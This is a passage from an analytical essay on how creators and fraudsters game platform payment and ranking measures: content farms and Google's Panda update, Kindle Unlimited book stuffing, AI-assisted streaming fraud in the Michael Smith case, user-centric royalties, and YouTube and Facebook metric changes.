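In *Inside the Mind of Demand Media's Richard Rosenblatt*, Malik recounts asking Rosenblatt about the charge that Demand was flooding the internet with unwanted material. "People actually want the information and we are providing it," Rosenblatt replied. He gave the example of the 50,000 people a month who searched for ways to make detergent at home.

Newspapers and magazines had neglected many such questions. Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter who wrote for Demand for a week in 2010 and described it in the Columbia Journalism Review, found about 270,000 titles waiting for writers. Some were about dog wheelchairs or Hungarian customs rules, and one was "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies". Spangler pointed out that no editor would have commissioned the pony article, because no editor could have known that anyone wanted it. Demand's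 software also favoured topics with few existing pages, so many of its articles probably took few readers from other publishers.

Critics replied that an article could match a common search and still answer it badly. Demand's programs estimated the value of a topic before the article existed, so a good article and a poor one on the same topic began with the same predicted income. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) relays a complaint from the investor Bo Peabody about the search "how to roast a chicken". Google's top result was an eHow recipe that Peabody called "absolutely useless", while the top result on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, came from the food site Epicurious. This is one person's opinion of one search, but it shows how a cheap article could do harm by drawing readers away from the many good recipes that already existed.

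The writers' pay also gave them little reason to do careful work. Spangler spent three hours on a first article, about a medicinal plant, and earned $15. Spangler admitted it was "possibly wrong" because the research involved no doctors. After that, Spangler looked for easy titles, skimped on research and finished a piece on lawnmower recalls in about 20 minutes. Spangler earned $360 for more than 40 hours of work. The pony article took another three hours and earned nothing. The editors sent back the first draft because it suggested renting ponies, which the title ruled out. They rejected the second, which proposed substitutes such as yaks and camels, because it cited no authority that recommended hiring them. Demand dropped any article that failed twice.

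Other writers did better. Demand put Spangler in touch with Hayley Harrison, who had written about 7,000 pieces and could make $60 an hour. Spangler thought Harrison's articles were clearly better because they were concise and easy to understand. Overall, Roth judged that some of Demand's output was worthless, some was pretty good and none was great.

Michael Arrington, founder of the technology site TechCrunch, feared a "race to the bottom" in which cheap articles would drive out anyone who put time and effort into their work. This is premise 4 of the argument from precedent, but Arrington was making a prediction and said it had not happened yet. Newspapers were laying people off at the time, but they had many other problems, and the layoffs helped Demand as much as Demand contributed to the layoffs. Demand said in its annual report that the weak job market and the cuts at newspapers had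 made it easier to find writers.

### Google's Panda update

Demand Media went public in January 2011 at $17 a share. The stock closed its first day at $22.65, which valued the company at nearly $1.9 billion, compared with $1.56 billion for the New York Times Company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011).

Demand depended on Google for both readers and revenue. In 2011, 54 percent of eHow's page views came from Google searches, and 33 percent of Demand's total revenue came from its advertising and content deals with Google.

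On 24 February 2011, four weeks after the shares began trading, Google announced a change to its ranking software in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). The change, which Google's engineers called Panda, applied only in the United States at first, where it noticeably affected 11.8 percent of searches. It ranked sites lower if they copied from others or offered readers little, and higher if they had original research and analysis.

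Google's search chief, Amit Singhal, explained the problem in an interview excerpted in McGee's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update*. Google had recently rebuilt its index so that it could add new pages much faster. Bad pages used to be random gibberish, which Google's spam team had learned to catch, but many were now readable prose with little substance. To demote them, Google had to write software that estimated quality, which was much harder than detecting gibberish.

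Google did not publish the signals that Panda used, because producers would have learned to imitate them. This is the danger that Goodhart's law describes. Instead, Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) listed questions that site owners could ask themselves, including:

- Would you trust the information in this article?
- Did an expert or enthusiast write it, or is it more shallow?
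- Does the site have overlapping articles on the same topic with slightly different keywords?
- Would you be comfortable giving the site your credit card number?
- Does the site choose topics by guessing what will rank well in search engines?

The last question nearly describes Demand's business. Answering the others takes a reader's considered judgement, which clicks do not measure. Google also had a rough check on whether users agreed with its choices. Shortly before Panda, it had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their own search results. Panda did not use this data, but it dealt with 84 percent of the several dozen most-blocked sites. The figure comes from Google, and people who install such a tool probably dislike content farms more than most. Even so, it is better evidence than a rise in clicks would have been, because blocking a site is a deliberate act.

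### Which sites Panda hit

The first version of Panda did not hurt eHow, its most famous target. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, cites figures from the search-data firm Sistrix that showed no loss for eHow, while rivals such as Mahalo fell. According to SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?*, eHow gained a lot of traffic as other sites fell, including some of Demand's own. eHow's US audience peaked in March 2011.

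Google then made a second, smaller change that affected about 2 percent of American searches and extended to more rarely visited sites. Poynter's *Demand Media shares drop as it defends eHow decline* reports that Sistrix estimated a 66 percent drop in eHow's prominence in search results in April, a figure Demand called "significantly overstated". Demand later admitted in its annual report that there had been a "substantial reduction" in visits from Google. The company's traffic fell nearly 25 percent between January and July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*, and its shares fell from $24.57 in March to $5.62 by October.

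It is much harder to say which sites Panda demoted by mistake. Suite101, which published articles by freelance writers, complained publicly that its losses were undeserved. The complaint does not prove an error, but no one outside Google could check the decision because the signals were secret. Cutts conceded that any ranking change has "some losses" and hoped for many more wins. Site owners could object in an online forum that Google's staff read. The formal appeal that Cutts described applied to penalties imposed by staff, so it was little help to a site demoted by a general software change.

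### How the business model ended

Demand Media kept growing at first after Panda. Its revenue rose 28 percent in 2011, and page views on its own sites rose 26 percent. But it invested less in new articles, deleted some old ones and planned to publish fewer short pieces on eHow. By September 2013, eHow's monthly audience in the United States had fallen from 70.5 million to 46.3 million, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Demand Media reported that its content revenue in the last quarter of 2015 was 44 percent lower than a year earlier.

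Google's changes most likely caused the sharp fall in 2011, because the timing fits and Demand itself blamed them. They explain less of the later decline. Demand attributed the 2015 decline partly to lower advertising income per view, and had been warning investors since at least its 2011 report that advertisers were moving money to social networks.

The company renamed itself Leaf Group and tried to shed its reputation. Its chief executive says in AdExchanger's *Leaf Group CEO Details Its Commerce-Focused Rebrand And Acquisition By Graham Holdings* that its health site, Livestrong, kept fewer than a tenth of its roughly 400,000 articles. Graham Holdings (2021) bought the company for about $323 million, roughly a sixth of its value on its first day of trading, although by then it no longer had the domain-name business.

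Google could do this much damage because content farms had no other source of readers as large. Google also had a reason to act, even though it earned money from the advertisements on eHow's pages. People who kept finding useless recipes at the top of Google could switch to Bing, and Google would lose far more than its share of eHow's advertising revenue. It is less clear whether today's platforms have as strong a reason to act against AI-made works.

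The practice of choosing topics from search data survived Google's Panda update, which penalized sites that did this cheaply and badly but let publishers who wrote better articles continue in much the same way. Spangler had noted in 2010 that most news organizations already tailored their stories to search engines. Ken Doctor, a newspaper analyst whom Spangler interviewed, expected search data to figure prominently within five years in deciding what reporters covered.

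### Content farms with AI

Most of the cost of a Demand article was the writer's fee, which generative AI can nearly eliminate. The table applies Demand's 2009 advertising income of $10.69 per 1,000 views to three articles. The costs of the second and third are hypothetical.

| Article | Cost | Views needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Media, 2009 | $17.70 | about 1,660 |
| AI writes it for nothing, people still edit it | $2.70 | about 250 |
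| AI writes and edits it for 10 cents | $0.10 | about 9 |

At 10 cents an article, a producer hardly needs to predict which topics will pay. It can publish on all of them and see which ones attract readers. It also has little reason to keep a human editor, who would multiply the cost of each article by more than 25. An article can easily get the nine views it needs to break even within a day, so the economics no longer rule out news.

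In March 2024, Google replaced its policy on automatically generated text with a ban on "scaled content abuse" (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). The ban covers generating many pages of content mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". It can therefore apply to a farm staffed entirely by people, while still allowing a site to use AI to help its readers. Google warns in separate guidance that using AI to make many pages "without adding value for users" may break the rule.

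The new rule is difficult to apply because it depends on a producer's purpose and on how useful the pages are. Rosenblatt would have said that eHow existed to help users, and this was true of some of its articles. Google nevertheless acted quickly. According to Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained*, Google's staff penalized many sites with large amounts of AI-made and low-grade material the same month the company announced the rules.

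NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found 49 sites written mostly or entirely by AI in April 2023, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. By March 2026 its list had reached 3,006, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. The Decoder reports in *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* that the count had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. NewsGuard was clearly finding sites faster than it had earlier in the year, since even finding all 3,006 in that year would have averaged only about 250 a month.

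Some of this increase probably reflects better detection. For the first count, NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, which would have missed any site whose owner had removed those phrases. They now use software from Pangram Labs to flag sites where AI wrote a substantial share of the text, then review the results themselves. The count also doesn't measure how many people read these sites.

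NewsGuard's category is also broader than the content farms of 2011. NewsGuard (2026) defines AI content farms as sites that mass-produce AI-generated and often inaccurate material to earn advertising revenue or spread propaganda. NewsGuard offers its list of these sites to advertisers as well as platforms, so an advertiser can now refuse to fund a site even if a search engine still sends it readers. This could be as damaging as a fall in search rankings for a farm that depends on advertising, but it would have little effect on a site whose owner is willing to lose money to spread propaganda.

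## Payment from a shared pool: Kindle Unlimited and music streaming

Content farms such as eHow earned money from advertising, so an article reduced another website's income only if it took that site's readers. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription, and the large music streaming services instead pay creators from a shared pool of subscription money. A producer who adds works to one of these services can reduce other creators' income without taking any of their readers or listeners.

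### How a shared pool divides money

Let *P* be the money in the pool for one month, and *U* the number of units that all subscribers consume, which may be loans, pages or streams. The pay per unit, *r*, is

*r* = *P* ÷ *U*

and a creator whose works account for *u* of those units earns *u* × *r*.

Suppose the pool holds $1,000 and subscribers read 100,000 pages. Each page earns 1 cent, so an author with 10,000 of those pages earns $100. A producer then adds books of filler and gets the service to count another 25,000 pages, either through fake accounts or because subscribers flick through the books. The total is now 125,000 pages and the rate drops to 0.8 cents. The author earns $80, despite having as many readers as before. The producer earns $200, which equals the other authors' combined loss.

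Books that people want to read also add pages, but they may attract new subscribers, whose fees enlarge the pool. The rate does not fall if the new books bring in at least as much money per page as the pool already pays. In the example, the extra 25,000 pages would have to add at least $250. Subscribers may also read the new books instead of the old ones. In that case *U* and the rate stay the same, but the older authors earn less because fewer of their pages are read.

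### Kindle Unlimited's flat fee

Amazon launched Kindle Unlimited in July 2014. At first it paid self-published authors a fee, the same for every book, each time a subscriber borrowed a book and read 10 percent of it. Packer (2015), in *228 KENPs is average read per borrow on Kindle Unlimited*, tracked this fee from month to month. It fell from $1.54 in August 2014, the first full month, to $1.33 by October, when a number of authors left in protest. In June 2015 it was $1.35. By then Amazon had more than doubled the payment pool, to $11.3 million a month, but the number of loans had grown even faster.

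A reader reaches the 10 percent mark on page 3 of a 30-page booklet but on page 30 of a 300-page novel, and both authors earn the same $1.35. Authors responded with what Packer calls a "mini industry of very short books". Amazon said authors had complained about the rule, and Publishers Weekly (2015) quotes the company agreeing that a single fee for every length might not align authors' interests with readers'.

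The booklets had not taken over the service, though. Subscribers read 1.9 billion pages in June 2015. Packer calculates that this was about 228 pages for each paid loan, or some 42,000 words, so many subscribers must have been reading whole novels.

### Payment per page

From 1 July 2015, Amazon divided the pool by pages read. *Amazon Kindle announces the new policy* (BroadwayWorld, 2015) reproduces the company's announcement, which gave the example of a $10 million pool and 100 million pages read. At that rate, 100 people who finished a 100-page book would earn its author $1,000. But subscribers were already reading 19 times as many pages as in the example. Written Word Media, a marketing company that tracks the payments, puts the first month's rate at 0.58 cents a page, so those 100 readers would have earned the author $58.

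Amazon counts standardized pages of roughly 185 words, so that authors gain nothing by using large type. By this measure, 300 pages is a short novel and 3,000 pages is nearly the length of *War and Peace*. The table compares the two payment rules, using the flat fee for June 2015 and a rounded rate of half a cent per page.

| Length of book | Flat fee | Page at which the flat fee fell due | Per-page payment if the reader reaches the end |
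|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pages | $1.35 | 3 | $0.15 |
| 300 pages | $1.35 | 30 | $1.50 |
| 3,000 pages | $1.35 | 300 | $15.00 |

The booklet loses almost nine-tenths of its income, and a 270-page book earns the same under both rules. The Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* warned that the change could slash the earnings of whole classes of authors, while those who wrote long books would gain if people finished them. In *Subscription Models for Literature*, Howey defended the new rule, arguing that critics were comparing a payment for a loan with the royalty on a sale, and that Amazon's count could credit a 300-page printed book with nearly twice as many pages.

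In principle, payment per page does not favour long books, since reading ten 300-page novels generates as much income for authors as reading one 3,000-page book. But Amazon's page count was unreliable. Schneier explains in *Amazon Unlimited Fraud* that a Kindle could register which page was open but not whether anyone had read it. Amazon therefore paid according to the furthest page reached, so a reader who jumped from page 1 to page 3,000 counted as having read everything in between.

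### Book stuffing

Authors soon learned to pad their books. They usually put a new story at the front of a file, filled the rest with older novels or other "bonus" material, and gave the reader some reason to skip to the back. Other authors called this book stuffing. The same old novels could appear in one book after another. According to Axios' *What we're reading* (2018), which summarizes an investigation by the journalist Sarah Jeong, a 3,000-page book could earn about $14 per reader, and some authors made six figures a month. Because the subscription cost $9.99, a stuffed book could earn more from the pool than its reader had paid, and the difference came out of other authors' earnings.

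Some producers made money from books that nobody read. According to Rossis (2017), David Gaughran, an author who wrote often about such schemes, found that five of the top 20 free books in the Kindle store were each about 2,500 pages long, had come out within the past week and had no reviews. The scammers had typically copied a real author's book, run it through software that swapped words for synonyms, and hired a click farm, a business that fakes activity from large numbers of accounts. At the June 2017 rate, each account that paged through to the end of such a book earned the scammer about $10.50. Crude software was good enough for this, years before modern chatbots, because the text didn't have to be readable.

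### Amazon's corrections and the cost to other authors

Amazon changed the rules several times. In February 2016 it revised how it counted pages (Packer, *Kindle Unlimited October KENP payout rate rises to a high of $0.0052*). It also limits payment to 3,000 pages per title for each customer (Vappingo, *Kindle Unlimited Page Reads*). A limit that high still allowed a payment of $13 or $14, and probably gave stuffers a length to aim for.

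In June 2018 Amazon capped bonus material at 10 percent of a book. Gaughran (2018), in *Amazon Faces Test Of Book Stuffing Policy*, welcomed the cap but reported that one well-known stuffer was already boasting of a loophole. Amazon also forbids authors to reward people for reading. Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* rules out cash, gift certificates, contest entries and bonus content, among other things. (Amazon renamed the service in October 2026, but left the rules and the price of $11.99 a month alone, as McNeal (2026), in *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*, reports.)

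Schneier points out that this kind of fraud costs Amazon nothing directly. The company has already decided how much to pay out, and the fraud affects only who gets it. Google, by contrast, had risked losing users to Bing over content farms. Gaughran accused Amazon of a "catch-and-release approach" to cheats. Amazon has an indirect reason to act, since it needs authors to keep enrolling their books. Friedman reports that some authors said they had left because of the scams.

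Under the shared-pool formula, honest authors bear the loss from fake and stuffed pages. If those pages make up 5 percent of the total, every other author earns 5 percent less than they would without them. Nobody outside Amazon knows the true share. Written Word Media's monthly figures for the pool in 2018 add up to about $268 million, so a 5 percent share would have cost honest authors about $13 million that year. Amazon also paid bonuses to the authors with the most pages read, which favoured stuffers, and Self-Publishing Advice warned that clumsy enforcement of the 2018 cap could punish legitimate authors along with the cheats.

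The pay per page is an unreliable test of whether filler is spreading, because Amazon reviews the size of the pool every month to keep it "compelling" for authors and can add money when the rate looks too low. The rate fell from 0.58 cents in July 2015 to 0.41 cents in January 2016, and has stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 cents in most months since. The pool grew from $11.5 million in July 2015 to $58.1 million in June 2025, and Amazon reports that authors earned $67.0 million for June 2026.

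Amazon's control of the pool also limits what we can learn from the rate about generative AI. The rate was 0.458 cents per page in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 0.462 cents in November 2024. Either AI-made books had not diluted the payment per page by then, or Amazon had added enough money to the pool to offset the dilution. In both cases, authors may still have lost readers to those books.

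### Thirty seconds of music

Each music service pays a percentage of its revenue into one pool for songwriters and another for performers and record companies. A song's share of all streams determines its share of the money, and one stream usually earns less than a cent. Amazon pays for a page only the first time a given subscriber reads it, while music services pay for a song every time it plays.

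Spotify counts a stream once someone has listened for 30 seconds, and other services use similar thresholds. A 31-second track therefore earns as much as a ten-minute one. The American funk band Vulfpeck exploited this in 2014 with *Sleepify*, an album of ten silent tracks, each just over 30 seconds long. The band asked fans to play it on repeat overnight. Eight hours allows about 900 plays, worth roughly $4.50 at half a cent each. Vulfpeck earned about $20,000 before Spotify removed the album, and used the money for a tour with free admission.

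The threshold may have changed ordinary songs too. A 2019 Quartz analysis found that the average song on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, shrank from about 3 minutes 50 seconds in 2013 to about 3 minutes 30 seconds in 2018. The timing fits the growth of streaming, but songs have been short before. Early twentieth-century discs held only about three minutes of music per side, and many hits of the 1960s were under three minutes. Easy skipping could have shortened songs even without the payment rule, since listeners bored by a long introduction can move on at once.

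Albums, by contrast, got longer. Someone who plays all 25 tracks of Drake's *Scorpion* (2018) generates two and a half times as many streams as someone who plays a ten-track album, and streams count towards chart positions as well as royalties. Chris Brown released a 45-track album in 2017. Long albums resemble book stuffing, except that a listener cannot skip to the end of an album and trigger payment for the tracks in between. Fans who play 45 tracks for at least 30 seconds each have arguably received something for their money. These changes show that musicians fit their work to the unit of payment, as premise 2 of the argument from precedent predicts, but they don't show that the music got worse by any of the four tests of quality.

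Since 2024, Spotify has required a track to reach 1,000 streams within a year before it earns any recording royalties. Recordings of rain, white noise and similar sounds must also last at least two minutes to earn them. The stream minimum withholds only a few dollars a year per affected track, but many of those tracks belong to honest beginners.

### Perfect Fit Content

A platform can also favour cheap works itself. In a Harper's Magazine article and her book *Mood Machine* (2025), the journalist Liz Pelly described a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content. Drawing on internal messages and interviews with former employees, she reported that Spotify got inexpensive background music from production companies and placed it on playlists for concentration, sleep or dinner. The tracks appeared under the names of nonexistent artists, some with invented biographies. By her account, well over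 a hundred Spotify playlists came to consist almost entirely of such music.

Replacing one track with another saves Spotify money only if the new track comes on better terms, because otherwise Spotify pays out the same percentage of its revenue. Pelly reported that the suppliers accepted terms that left Spotify a better margin, so the company gained whenever listeners heard their tracks instead of an ordinary record label's. The musicians usually got a single fee and gave up most of their rights. A jazz musician who recorded some of the tracks told Pelly that the session players rushed through many pieces in one sitting, mostly in single takes, and were most often told to play more simply.

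Spotify told Pelly that it had not encouraged its staff to add this music to playlists. In 2017 it had rejected earlier reports, saying it had never created fake artists. It has also pointed to growing demand for music that suits particular activities. That demand is real, and session musicians recorded anonymous background music for shops and films long before streaming.

Pelly and Spotify disagree partly about whether listeners chose this music. Play counts cannot settle the question, because someone who starts a playlist called "Deep Focus" has chosen a mood and left the tracks to Spotify. Each track collects streams by being on the list, and a different pianist in the same place would have had most of the same plays. A survey or a blind comparison could test whether listeners are just as happy with the cheaper tracks. If they are, the musicians who lost their places have still lost income,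 but it is much harder to argue that quality has declined.

### The Michael Smith case

The people who played Perfect Fit tracks were real, but Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, supplied both the songs and fake listeners. Prosecutors described the scheme in the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024).

Smith bought email addresses in bulk and used them to open accounts on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. He usually chose family plans because they cost less per person. Software then played his songs around the clock on rented computers. In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a summary of the business:

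- 52 cloud-computing accounts, each running 20 fake listeners, made 1,040 listeners.
- Each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams.
- At half a cent per stream, the income would be $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

At 636 songs a day, each song played for an average of 2 minutes 16 seconds. If the software had skipped to the next song after 30 seconds, it could have produced over four times as many paid streams. It probably played songs nearly to the end to look like a human listener.

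Smith's main difficulty was a shortage of songs. The services looked for individual songs with suspicious numbers of plays, so he had to spread the streams across many songs. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote to an accomplice in 2019. He first used a music publicist's catalogue and then offered to sell fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material.

From 2018 Smith got his songs from the chief executive of an AI music company. Their contract provided for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, in return for the greater of $2,000 or 15 percent of the streaming income. The executive described the product as "instant music". Smith gave the files names such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as "Calorie Event". By June 2019 he was earning about $110,000 a month, and he asked for another 10,000 songs to spread the streams over more tracks.

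AI was useful to Smith because it could produce enough different songs to avoid suspicion. Unlike a content farm's articles, the songs didn't have to attract an audience. The fraud began about a year before the AI songs, which removed the limit on its size. At times Smith had as many as 10,000 active accounts. In one month of 2023 they generated 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

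Several organizations challenged Smith. One distributor questioned a song in March 2018 and announced in October that it would remove all of his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. In 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects royalties for American songwriters, stopped paying him. Smith denied everything each time, and his representatives assured the collective that he wrote the music himself. The scheme still ran until 2024, perhaps because he used several distributors and services and each saw only part of it.

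Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026 and agreed to forfeit over $8 million. Sentencing was scheduled for 29 July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him on 6 October to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*.

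Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had hardly affected any artist or songwriter. For any one musician, this is nearly true. Smith boasted in 2024 of 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or 0.3 cents per stream. At that rate, the busy month in 2023 brought in about $243,000, or $2.9 million a year if sustained. The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry put worldwide streaming revenue from recorded music at $19.3 billion in 2023. A musician who earned $10,000 from streaming that year would therefore have lost about $1.50 to Smith. No one would notice or sue over such a small loss, but all the musicians' losses together added up to everything he took. The prosecution and the music industry disputed the lawyers' claim, and the pool's formula supports them on the total loss.

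### AI-made music on Deezer

Smith's case is little evidence of how common such fraud is. The best figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since early 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. They accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer judged that up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, and it does not pay royalties on streams it identifies as fake.

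Fully AI-made tracks make up half of the uploads to Deezer, but if the 2025 share of fraud still applies, genuine listening to them accounts for only around 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. That listening is nonetheless widespread. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, according to Deezer's own data, 57 percent of people have fully AI-made music in their playlists, although 74 percent of streaming users surveyed thought they had none.

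Deezer's figures may not hold for other services. Deezer keeps AI-made tracks out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, which must reduce their audience, so a service without that policy could have a higher share of genuine streams. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it has some interest in making the problem look serious. It concludes that most people who upload these tracks intend fraud, but its figure is a share of streams, not of uploaders. A few people running bots could generate most of the streams while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody plays.

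In July 2026 Deezer began deleting AI-made tracks that were linked to fraud or had gone unplayed for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deleting the unplayed tracks tidies the catalogue but doesn't raise musicians' income, because a track without streams takes no money from the pool.

### Paying by each listener's own use

Producers in all these cases looked for the cheapest way to supply whatever the pool paid for, whether that was an opened booklet, a page or 30 seconds of sound. This was so profitable because a subscriber's use could direct far more money to producers than the subscriber had paid. Each of Smith's fake listeners was supposed to earn about $95 a month from an account that cost a few dollars.

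User-centric payment removes that possibility. The service divides the creators' share of each subscriber's fee only among the works that subscriber used. Suppose two people each contribute $7 to the pool. One plays 10 songs by a folk band, and the other leaves sleep sounds running for 990 tracks.

| | Streams | Proportional payment | User-centric payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk band | 10 | $0.14 | $7.00 |
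| Sleep sounds | 990 | $13.86 | $7.00 |

Under proportional payment, nearly all of the folk fan's money goes to recordings that the fan has never heard.

Smith's original plan would have lost money under the user-centric rule. If a family plan cost $15 a month for six accounts, as was common at the time, and 70 percent of the fee went to creators, his 1,040 accounts would have cost $2,600 a month and returned at most $1,820, instead of the $99,216 he expected. The assumed price is probably about right. At $2.50 per account per month, 10,000 accounts would have cost $1.2 million over four years, and prosecutors say Smith moved $1.3 million between 2020 and 2023 to pay for accounts and promote the scheme.

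Fraud would still be profitable for anyone who used other people's accounts. A thief who broke into a rarely used account could capture most of its subscription fee with a handful of streams, so the rule might even make such accounts more attractive to steal.

Dividing each subscriber's fee among only the works that subscriber used would help less against book stuffing. A stuffed book could no longer earn $14 from a $9.99 subscription. But if a subscriber read ten ordinary 300-page novels and then jumped to the end of a 3,000-page stuffed book, the stuffed book would still receive half of that subscriber's money. Amazon would also have to stop counting skipped pages as read. In music, a listener's play of a short song would still earn as much as a play of a long one. Spotify would still have a reason to prefer suppliers with cheaper contracts, although people who play background music all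 day would no longer direct other subscribers' fees towards it.

Honest musicians would gain less than the folk band in the example. In 2021 France's Centre national de la musique, a public body, published a simulation based on data from Spotify and Deezer. The ten most popular artists would have lost about 17 percent of their income. Artists ranked below 10,000th would have gained about 5 percent on average, but they earned so little that this came to a few euros a year at most. The larger shifts were between genres. Classical music gained and rap lost, probably because rap listeners stream more on average.

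SoundCloud, a service popular with independent musicians, adopted user-centric payment for some of its artists in 2021. Deezer had campaigned for the idea, but in 2023 it settled on a compromise with Universal Music that kept the common pool and gave double weight to artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners. The double weighting makes it harder to profit from songs spread across thousands of invented artists, but it also moves money from small musicians to established ones.

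## Video and social feeds: what each change of measure produced

When Amazon began paying authors per page read instead of per loan, some stopped writing booklets and started padding long books. YouTube and Facebook have changed their measures more often than Amazon. They use them mostly to rank works, but a higher-ranked video usually earns more from advertising too. Both companies publicly explained most of their changes, so we can compare what they hoped for with what producers made next.

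### YouTube's move from views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos with many views. A view required only a click, so uploaders could gain views with misleading thumbnails. In 2011 and early 2012, uploaders whom other users called "reply girls" posted quick responses to popular videos, with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. YouTube listed the responses next to the originals, and many people clicked on them but soon left.

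YouTube explained its new measure in a blog post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Its software would now favour videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, including time spent on later videos. The company reasoned that people who watch more must be happier with what they find, and added that longer viewing would bring its partners more revenue.

When YouTube began favouring watch time, people immediately clicked less and watched more. This is good evidence that the change reduced misleading thumbnails, since people who feel tricked tend to leave early. It is weaker evidence that viewers were happier, because YouTube judged the change by the same measure it favoured.

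Some creators shortened their videos so that more people would reach the end, and others lengthened them. YouTube told both groups that the tactic could backfire. But even a rambling 20-minute video earns more watch time per view than any five-minute video if the average viewer stays for six minutes. Independent animators complained that they could not compete, because a few minutes of animation can take months to draw. In 2018 the Pew Research Center followed more than 170,000 chains of recommendations and found that the videos grew longer at each step, from an average of about nine and a half minutes to nearly 15.

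Creators had a direct financial reason, in addition to watch time, to make videos at least ten minutes long. For years, YouTube allowed advertising breaks in the middle of a video only if it reached that length.

### Surveys and "quality watch time"

Critics inside and outside the company said the new measure rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, as Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*. In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it estimated from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it had two more internal measures. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including on comments. The company hoped the other, "quality watch time", would identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, but it had not yet decided how to calculate it.

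Some advertisers began boycotting YouTube in March 2017, and YouTube responded by removing ads from videos it considered questionable. Some channels lost millions of dollars, and their owners complained that YouTube had punished harmless videos without explaining why.

Surveys and likes reflect users' considered judgement better than watch time does, but they come mostly from people who chose to watch the video. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, gave the example of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Organized groups can also push a score down. In December 2018, large numbers of users disliked YouTube's year-in-review video to protest the company's policies.

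YouTube's next correction relied less on the audience. In January 2019 it said it was hiring people to rate videos under guidelines from Google's search business, and would train its software on their ratings. That December it reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching recommended misinformation and other "borderline" videos from channels they did not subscribe to. Outsiders could not check the figure. But a channel's fans cannot raise reviewers' ratings the way they can raise likes, which is a clear advantage.

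### Mass-produced videos for children

None of these measures of audience response works well for very young children, who often watch whatever plays next and cannot fill in a survey. In 2017 the BBC, the New York Times and the writer James Bridle described children's videos in which familiar cartoon characters did violent or sexual things. People called the affair Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. The uploaders chose topics much as Demand Media had, by combining popular search terms such as "learn colors" and "finger family" with the names of famous characters. Bridle could not always tell whether people or software had put a video together.

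Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, measured how easily a small child could come across such a video. They trained software on 4,797 human-reviewed videos to recognize inappropriate ones. A second program imitated a toddler by searching for a term, opening one of the top ten results at random and following ten randomly chosen recommendations. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each term.

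These walks led to at least one inappropriate video 3.5 percent of the time when they started from terms related to the scandal, with the inappropriate words removed, and 1.3 percent of the time when they started from ordinary children's terms. The paper's abstract calls such an encounter "likely", which is too strong for a single session. But children watch often, and a child who took 20 such walks at the higher rate would have about an even chance of seeing an inappropriate video.

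The software probably also missed many disturbing videos. Papadamou and colleagues checked 300 of the videos it had labeled appropriate and found that about five (1.6 percent) were disturbing. If that rate held throughout, the software missed over eight disturbing videos for every inappropriate one it caught, and a ten-video walk had a roughly 15 percent chance of including a disturbing video it had missed. But five videos are too few for a firm estimate, and some of the walks started from inappropriate search terms.

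By May 2019, 20.5 percent of the videos that people had identified as disturbing were offline, but 9.65 percent of the suitable ones were too, which suggests that some videos had disappeared for reasons other than enforcement. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) shows examples that were still available in May 2022. In 2021 YouTube warned that channels made up mostly of low-quality children's videos could lose their advertising income. Its list of warning signs included videos that claimed to be educational but taught nothing.

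### Facebook's move from clicks to comments

In the early 2010s many publishers relied on their Facebook pages, which anyone could follow, to bring readers to their websites, and they wrote headlines that withheld the point of the story. In August 2014 Facebook said it would demote links if people who clicked on them came straight back. The company had surveyed users and found that they preferred informative headlines 80 percent of the time.

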